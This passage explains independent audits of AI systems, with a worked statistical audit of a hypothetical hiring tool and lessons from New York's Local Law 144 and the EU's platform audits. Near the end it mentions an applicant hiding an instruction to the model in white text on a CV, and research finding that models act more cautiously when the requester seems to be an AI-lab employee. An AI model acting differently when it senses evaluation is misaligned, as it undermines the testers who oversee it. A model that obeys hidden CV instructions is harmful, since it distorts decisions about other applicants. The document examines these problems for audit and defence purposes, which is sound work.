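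Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, although it would have to explain this publicly. A gradual narrowing would be harder to notice, for example if employees stopped inviting METR to meetings. Transluce's promise to list every refused request is therefore a useful protection, and it would be good for METR to make the same promise. Social ties are harder to address. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, but friendship can also soften a report.

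The assessors' strongest argument is that outsiders miss some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Only someone inside the company can see whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research gains work from this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also concedes that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

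GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce has a way to escalate disagreements but is far from continuous. METR's presence at Anthropic is closer to the recommendation, but it is not an audit like the one Illinois will require. METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Its reports are best read as well-informed expert opinion from people the company chose to admit.

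### Researchers without an invitation

Some useful testing is done without the company's permission. Suppose a doctoral student opens a trial account with Pellam and submits 400 pairs of invented applications to look for a part-time penalty. If Pellam's terms of use forbid automated testing, the company could close her account or threaten to sue her, even if she is right about the penalty.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a safe harbour for such work. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. Companies have reason to be cautious, because they may be unable to tell whether someone trying to get around a model's safeguards plans to report the flaw or exploit it. Pellam could limit its promise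 to researchers who use invented applications, leave other people's data alone and report faults to Pellam before publishing them.

Legal protection is patchy. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue, and tests for bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety and bias research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Hurel and colleagues list safe harbour only as a clause for developers and evaluators to negotiate, so a student without a contract would not be covered.

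The EU's Code of Practice offers somewhat more. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they admit to test released models, as long as the evaluators follow rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But this covers only evaluators the company has accepted, and only models with systemic risk. The student testing Shortlister would have to rely on Pellam's goodwill.

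## Carrying out an audit and reading its report: a worked example

Shortlister's auditor starts work in April 2030. Under the agreed scope, part-time work may lower scores by at most two points. The scope doesn't specify whether this limit applies on average or to every applicant, or whom applicants with part-time work should be compared with. The auditor has to settle both questions before testing anything.

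### Turning claims into testable statements

Pellam tells customers that version 1.3 "treats part-time workers fairly", which nobody could prove or disprove. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, describe what a testable claim must contain: the system or component, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions, and the result that counts as acceptable. The auditor rewrites Pellam's claim accordingly:

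> When Shortlister 1.3 runs on the named version of Arkwell's model and scores applications like those Halvern received in 2029, an application showing part-time work scores, on average, at most two points lower than an otherwise identical one showing full-time work.

The conditions matter because robustness, the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or circumstances change, depends on the kind of change. A tool that ignores working hours may still react to the layout of a CV. Owotogbe and colleagues also want auditors to justify what they exclude and state how limited access to outside components, such as Arkwell's model, restricts the conclusion.

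The first 43 requirements came from 74 studies, and 128 practitioners were asked to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and comments from two practitioners led to a 44th requirement, the one on outside components. This suggests that people in the field find the requirements sensible, although only about 8% of those invited replied. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

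The auditor has to set the decision rule before seeing the evidence, just as Pellam has to with its own thresholds. Cen and Alur, who treat an audit as a hypothesis test, recommend this, and so does Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*. Shortlister's auditor counts a limit on scores or ratios as met only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of it, and as failed only if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is "not established". If the tool passed unless the auditor proved a failure, Pellam would benefit from a test too small to prove one.

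| Testable statement | Evidence | Met if |
|---|---|---|
| The women-to-men selection ratio is at least 0.80 where Halvern's recruiters stop reading | Version 1.3 re-ranks Halvern's 12,000 applications from 2029 | The whole interval is at or above 0.80 |
| Being a woman, part-time work and a long career gap each cost at most two points on average | 400 matched pairs for each | The whole interval is at or below two points |
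| Fewer than 5% of the past year's changes went live without a second person's approval | 59 randomly chosen change records | All 59 comply |
| Pellam calculates every customer's ratio each quarter and reacts to a bad one | All records for the first quarter of 2030, and a trial run with the 2029 data | No ratio is missing and the trial run sets off the alert |
| The same application gets scores more than five points apart as a PDF and as a Word file less than 0.1% of the time | 3,000 randomly chosen applications (added by the auditor) | No application fails |

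An audit's result can depend on which test the auditor chooses. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten frontier models and found that the tests agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models matched no better than chance. Models tended to favour women when a test forced them to choose, but showed male stereotypes in free text. Shortlister's auditor therefore tests the scores and rankings that Halvern uses, and doesn't rely on questions put to Arkwell's model in a chat window.

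### Sampling the change records

Pellam's release software lists 1,300 changes to Shortlister over the past year. The auditor first compares this list with the code history on Pellam's servers, because a sample drawn from the list can't include changes missing from it. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), from the US government's audit office, calls for this check and for defining a deviation before sampling. Here, a deviation is a change released without prior approval from a second person.

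The sample size of 59 comes from a short calculation. If 5% of all changes were deviations, each randomly chosen record would have a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all 59 comply would be:

0.95^59 = 0.0485

This is just under 5%, whereas 58 records would give 5.1%. If all 59 comply, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the changes fail to comply. The 95% confidence means that this method would wrongly clear a company with a 5% deviation rate in fewer than one in twenty audits. GAO generally accepts 90% confidence for such tests, which requires only 45 records, because its auditors also have other evidence about the same controls.

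At Pellam, two of the 59 records fail. One has no approval on file. In the other, an engineer approved her own change to the prompt, the standing instructions that Shortlister sends to Arkwell's model. Pellam suggests leaving out the first record because a colleague probably approved the change. But under the audit sampling standard from AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, a record that the auditor can't check counts as a deviation, so a company can't improve its result by losing paperwork.

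Two deviations weaken the conclusion considerably. For 60 records, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* puts the upper limit on the deviation rate at 4.9% with no deviations, 7.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The limits for 59 records are about the same.

Pellam then asks the auditor to sample more records. GAO advises against this unless the auditor planned it from the start, since it gives the company a second chance to pass. Suppose an auditor adds 34 records whenever the first 59 contain exactly one deviation, and passes the company if the new ones all comply. One deviation in 93 records would be acceptable if the auditor had planned to sample 93 from the start, but adding the second chance raises the probability that a company with a 5% deviation rate passes from 4.9% to 7.5%.

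The auditor looks for the cause instead. Pellam's release software requires a second approver for changes to code but not for changes to prompts. The auditor checks all 40 prompt changes made during the year and finds that nine had no second approver. This finding is more useful to Halvern than the percentage because a single prompt change can alter every applicant's score.

### Testing the tool

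Before testing version 1.3 for a part-time penalty, the auditor runs the same 400 pairs on version 1.2, which has a known penalty of about five points. The test measures a penalty of 4.8 points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this a positive control. If the test had missed the penalty in version 1.2, finding none in version 1.3 would have been no evidence that it was gone. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often have suitable models for such checks but almost never report how often their tests catch the problem.

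Version 1.3 does fairly well:

| Test | Result | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women-to-men selection ratio | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1.05 | Met |
| Cost of being a woman | 0.2 points | −0.8 to 1.2 | Met |
| Cost of part-time work | 0.4 points | −0.6 to 1.4 | Met |
| Cost of a long career gap | 1.3 points | 0.3 to 2.3 | Not established |

The file-format test has a precedent in an earlier audit of two commercial personality-prediction tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, which *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes. Both tools' results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as a CV's file format. Shortlister passes the test because none of the 3,000 applications has scores that differ by more than five points.

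No failures in 3,000 tests doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the auditor runs n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For the 59 change records, the shortcut gives 5.1%, which is close to the exact figure of 4.95%.

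Kaur uses the exact formula to calculate that it takes 299 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and almost 300,000 for one in 100,000. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Arkwell's auditor, who is worried about rare catastrophes, could not feasibly run enough test prompts to rule them out. For such risks, Kaur wants developers to admit this limitation and state what other evidence they rely on.

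The auditor also checks Pellam's monitoring. Pellam has calculated the first-quarter ratio for all 28 customers, and the monitoring software raises an alert when the auditor feeds it the 2029 data from Halvern. Pellam meets this criterion, but it has been doing these calculations for only one quarter.

### Recalculating the incident

According to Pellam's technical file, version 1.2 "breached the 0.80 floor" at Halvern. The auditor also checks this claim. Halvern's recruiters had opened 1,200 of 6,000 applications from men and 900 of 6,000 from women.

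Could chance explain the gap? Recruiters opened 17.5% of all applications. If men and women had the same underlying rate, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of:

√(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/6,000 + 1/6,000)) = 0.0069

The observed difference is 0.05, so z = 0.05/0.0069 ≈ 7.2, meaning the difference is about 7.2 standard errors from zero. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times.

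Whether the ratio was really below 0.80 is a separate question. The observed ratio is 0.75, and the standard error of its logarithm is:

√(1/900 − 1/6,000 + 1/1,200 − 1/6,000) = 0.040

Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.040), which is about 1.08, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.81, which just includes the floor of 0.80. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, an audit would still find a ratio of 0.75 or lower about 5% of the time.

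The auditor words the finding like this:

> Recruiters opened 15% of women's applications and 20% of men's. Chance is not a credible explanation for the gap. The ratio of 0.75 is below Pellam's floor of 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 0.81, so a breach is probable but not established. We cannot tell from these figures alone what caused the gap or whether it was lawful.

A less scrupulous auditor could have written "We found no statistically significant breach of the 0.80 floor". This is correct by the auditor's own rule, but most readers would take it to mean that women had been treated equally. Pellam's original wording errs slightly in the other direction.

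### Pellam's response and the final report

The auditor sends the draft to Pellam and Halvern on the same day and gives both ten working days to correct factual errors. Pellam raises three points.

It has found an email in which a colleague approved the change that had no approval on file. The mail server's records show that she sent it before the release, so the auditor withdraws that deviation. With one deviation left, the upper limit falls to about 7.8%, which is still above 5%.

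Pellam also calls the self-approved prompt change a one-off. The AUASB standard allows an auditor to treat a deviation as an anomaly only if the auditor has a high degree of certainty that it isn't typical of the rest. The auditor has already found eight others like it, so this one doesn't qualify as an anomaly.

Finally, Pellam asks the auditor to describe the career-gap result as "no significant penalty". The auditor refuses because the interval, 0.3 to 2.3, excludes zero. There is almost certainly a penalty, but it is unclear whether it exceeds two points. The report includes Pellam's objection and the auditor's reply.

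Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Shortlister's auditor recommends that Pellam make its release software require a second approver for prompts. The auditor also recommends that Pellam pay for a new career-gap test with 1,600 fresh pairs, which would narrow the margin to about half a point. The auditor would publish the results of both tests, so that the second can't replace the first without readers noticing.

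Halvern could reasonably install version 1.3 once Pellam has changed the release software. Until the new test is complete, Halvern's recruiters should also read every application with a long career gap, whatever its score.

### What the numbers leave open

These limits apply only to inputs like those in the sample. Halvern's applicants are mostly nurses, porters and clerks, so the results may not hold for Dunmore's shop managers. The same problem affects tests of general-purpose models. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

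Random samples also reveal little about failures that people look for on purpose. An applicant might hide an instruction to the model in white text on her CV. If only one such trick in 10,000 works, the low rate hardly matters, because an applicant who finds it can share it. Skilled attackers can test for this, but Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one attacker, each building on the last, as a single trial.

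The 3/n rule assumes that tests are independent. If the 3,000 applications had come from 300 templates, with ten versions of each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction would reduce them to the equivalent of 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1,600, independent tests. The upper limit would roughly double to 0.19%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a similar warning about test documents with shared authors or prompts. It adds that an auditor who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different calculation.

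A model may also treat auditors differently from other users. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but Shortlister's auditor sends the test applications through an ordinary customer account to be safe.

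Under the agreed scope, the report expires when Pellam changes the tool or the model, but its evidence can become outdated even if Pellam changes neither, for instance because more applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) accounts for this in fraud screening by adding an allowance for drift to the measured error rate. Suppose Halvern tolerates file-format failures in 0.5% of applications, and the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. The 3,000 clean tests, with their limit of 0.1%, would then support the tool's use for four months. After five months, no number of old tests would be enough, because drift alone could have raised the rate by 0.5 percentage points.

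### An early trial of a complete process

Two engineers told the auditor that Pellam's software skipped the approval of prompts because Pellam had added prompts later and never updated the rule. The auditor couldn't have learned this from test results. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none.

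Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built interviews into a complete procedure at Carnegie Mellon University. They call it assurance instead of auditing because they want it to continue throughout development and help the company improve. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to users, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of development on a four-level scale, once for how the team worked and once for the result. The whole system then gets one of four grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This formal grade is useful because it lets an auditor report a refusal without guessing what the company was hiding. A single overall grade is less helpful for a case like Shortlister's, where the tool did well and the release process didn't.

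The researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents. The interviews showed that managers had pushed for it to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and the firm never put the tool into use. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. An employee who would have to use it had no way to find out what effect it had on people. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some interviewees struggled to answer questions about early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, while problems are easy to fix and people still remember why they made their decisions.

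Six experts in auditing and governance also judged the procedure, mostly favourably. But one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it, and another found it too general.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the ratings of results. They also had no comparison group, and an ordinary review might have found the same problems. The funding came partly from PwC, a large accounting firm that sells assurance services, and from the US standards institute NIST.

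### A checklist for reading an audit report

Readers often don't have the numbers they need to check the arithmetic. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Even exact numbers can mislead if the reader doesn't know what the auditor counted. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Nobody can work out from this how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to a user.

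These questions work for a hiring tool or a frontier model:

| Ask about | What a good report contains | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A measurable limit for each claim, who chose it, and proof that it came before the test | "Fair", "safe" or "robust" with no number or definition |
| Version tested | The exact version of the system and of any supplied model, and whether it is the one in use | Only a product name |
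| Access refused | Each request the company turned down, its reason, and the questions left open | "Full cooperation", with no list of what the auditor saw |
| Sample | How the auditor chose it and from what, how many items, what counts as one item, and the margin of error | A percentage without the numbers behind it |
| Deviations | Every failure, its cause, and any the auditor withdrew, with the evidence | "Isolated exceptions" with no investigation |
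| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, who removed it, and whether the conclusions depend on it | Blank passages just where the evidence should be |
| Who paid | The payer, the fee terms, and any other work for the company | "Independent" with no further details |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the report's validity sooner | A certificate for the product with no end date |

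## What earlier compulsory audits have shown

Pellam agreed to a demanding audit because Halvern wouldn't install the tool without one. A company audited only because the law requires it has less reason to help the auditor. Two laws already require companies to publish independent audits of their algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, and the first audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in late 2024.

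### What a New York bias audit measures

Local Law 144 bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit mostly consists of calculating impact ratios, which work like Shortlister's selection ratio but cover more groups. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they don't have to look at age or disability.

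If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells such audits. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if recruiters read only the top 200 applications, and 130 of those come from men and 70 from women, the impact ratio for reaching the top 200 is 7% ÷ 13%, or 0.54. Halvern's recruiters also read from the top.

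Cen and Alur note that the city's rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it, or how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

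If Dunmore hired in New York, the law would cover Shortlister because of Dunmore's cut-off score of 70. An employer that used the tool as Halvern does could argue that the law doesn't apply, because the score only sets the order in which recruiters read applications and they then decide based on experience. However, recruiters would never read the applications near the bottom. The same tool could therefore need an audit at one employer and not at the other. Pellam would have no duties in either case, because the law applies to employers and employment agencies, not to vendors.

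Few employers visibly published audits at first. Fleischer-Black could report only five companies' results in *NYC AI Audit Law*, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students would have missed any notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

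The 95% of these employers for which no audit was found didn't necessarily break the law. Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Hiding a bad result can also cost less than publishing it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

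### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios, of which one audit can contain twenty or more, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

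Missing data make these ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.95. Another 500 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool selected none, the women's rate would fall to 190 ÷ 1,500, or 12.7%, and the ratio to 0.63.

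Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, under a deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%. An employer could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected.

Some audits used data that had little to do with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make almost any tool look fair. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

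Some auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed, which vendors often hold, and worried that vague rules would let bad actors pick favourable data.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but these rarely reached it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

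The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as auditor independence and data quality. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help.

The Comptroller concluded that the law let the department investigate without a complaint, which Wright and colleagues had thought it did not, and that the department rarely used this power. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, although it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints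 or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

The city has since become more assertive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public, so it is too early to tell whether enforcement of that law has improved.

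### The EU's audits of large platforms

The DSA requires a yearly audit of every online platform and search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm. In the first round EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

On paper, these auditors have much better access than New York's. Article 37 gives them access to all relevant data and to the company's premises, and the company must answer their questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details of this access, which extends to staff and algorithmic systems. The independence rules are also stricter. The auditor can't have done related non-audit work for the platform in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the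 result.

The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or to justify not doing so.

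In the first round, auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions to 18 of the 19 audited companies, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact. That count makes the results look worse than they were, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a 97% chance of passing each of 40 separate duties would pass all of them only about 30% of the time.

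The second round, published in November 2025, covered 23 services. Auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The first round's figure of 18 out of 19 can't be used to estimate the overall share in this larger group.

The reports are less impressive than the number of negative opinions. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises unjustified gaps in coverage and auditors who seemed reluctant to interpret the law. The auditors rarely meaningfully assessed systemic risks, such as those from the algorithms that choose what users see. Platforms also defined some of their own benchmarks. For example, the DSA requires them to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner. If a platform defines this as seven days, an auditor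 can confirm that it met the target without asking whether seven days is too long.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was unusually critical and reached unfavourable conclusions even on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The timing doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, but the switch could discourage other auditors from being as critical. The DSA didn't prevent it, and the Illinois act wouldn't prevent a similar switch.

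In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The investigation had begun two years earlier, before any auditor had reported, so the audits did not prompt it.

### Which failures the evidence supports

| Failure | New York | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule design | Strong evidence. Most employers that replied had exempted themselves, and the law sets no minimum ratio | Good evidence. The published reports show platforms' own benchmarks |
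| Access | Strong evidence of missing data on applicants; auditors' own accounts of trouble with vendors | Little public evidence either way, despite broad legal rights |
| Independence | Suggestive. The Comptroller's staff flagged some auditors, but the city has not investigated fully | One suggestive case, X |
| Enforcement | Strong evidence, from the test calls and the second review of 32 companies | Mixed. The Commission does fine platforms, but its use of the audits is unclear |

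Independence is the hardest of the four to judge from published reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had declared that tools "passed", sometimes when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published "fail" from that firm. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may never have posted the reports. A regulator could tell which only if auditors had to send it every report, including unpublished ones.

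The design failures matter most in New York, because better enforcement would achieve little as long as employers can exempt themselves. In the EU, the companies subject to audits are known, so clearer benchmarks would probably help more.

### In defence of the two laws

Before 2023, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different racial groups. Gerchick and colleagues could find low ratios, random test scores and missing data only because the law had forced some employers to publish. The platform audits are similarly useful. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses the audit reports to compare how platforms let influencers label paid posts.

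Wright and colleagues are critical of Local Law 144, but they think its most likely benefit is making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same. Applicants aren't necessarily better off as a result, since human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

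The platform audits also show that auditors can criticise the companies that pay them. In the first round, they found fault with almost every platform. It is less clear how much changed as a result, because nobody seems to have counted how many of the auditors' recommendations the platforms carried out.

### How far the lessons carry to AI developers

The lesson about coverage also applies to the EU's rules on hiring tools, because some providers can exempt themselves from those too, though Pellam cannot. The AI Act requires providers that do so to put their reasons in writing and register, which at least gives outsiders something to challenge.

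Frontier developers have less room to exempt themselves because the Illinois thresholds don't depend on how a company describes its internal procedures. The benchmark problem is more serious, because Arkwell writes the framework its auditor checks it against, just as a platform decides what "timely" means.

The two kinds of auditor also test very different things. A New York auditor counts decisions about thousands of real applicants, and auditors often got even this simple task wrong. Arkwell's auditor has no comparable record of catastrophes to count and has to rely on tests, documents and interviews. Good results in New York would therefore have been only weak evidence that frontier audits can work, but the failures there are a more relevant warning.

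The small number of frontier developers makes audits easier to oversee. If Illinois receives ten audit reports a year, officials can read them all closely and will easily notice if one is missing. It also means that an audit firm that loses a client after a critical report may struggle to find another.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend some easy fixes, such as having the enforcing agency keep all audits on one public page, in a standard format with the tool's version number, and having employers preserve old audits. In New York, employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Illinois could build a lasting archive by posting the redacted reports that developers send it.
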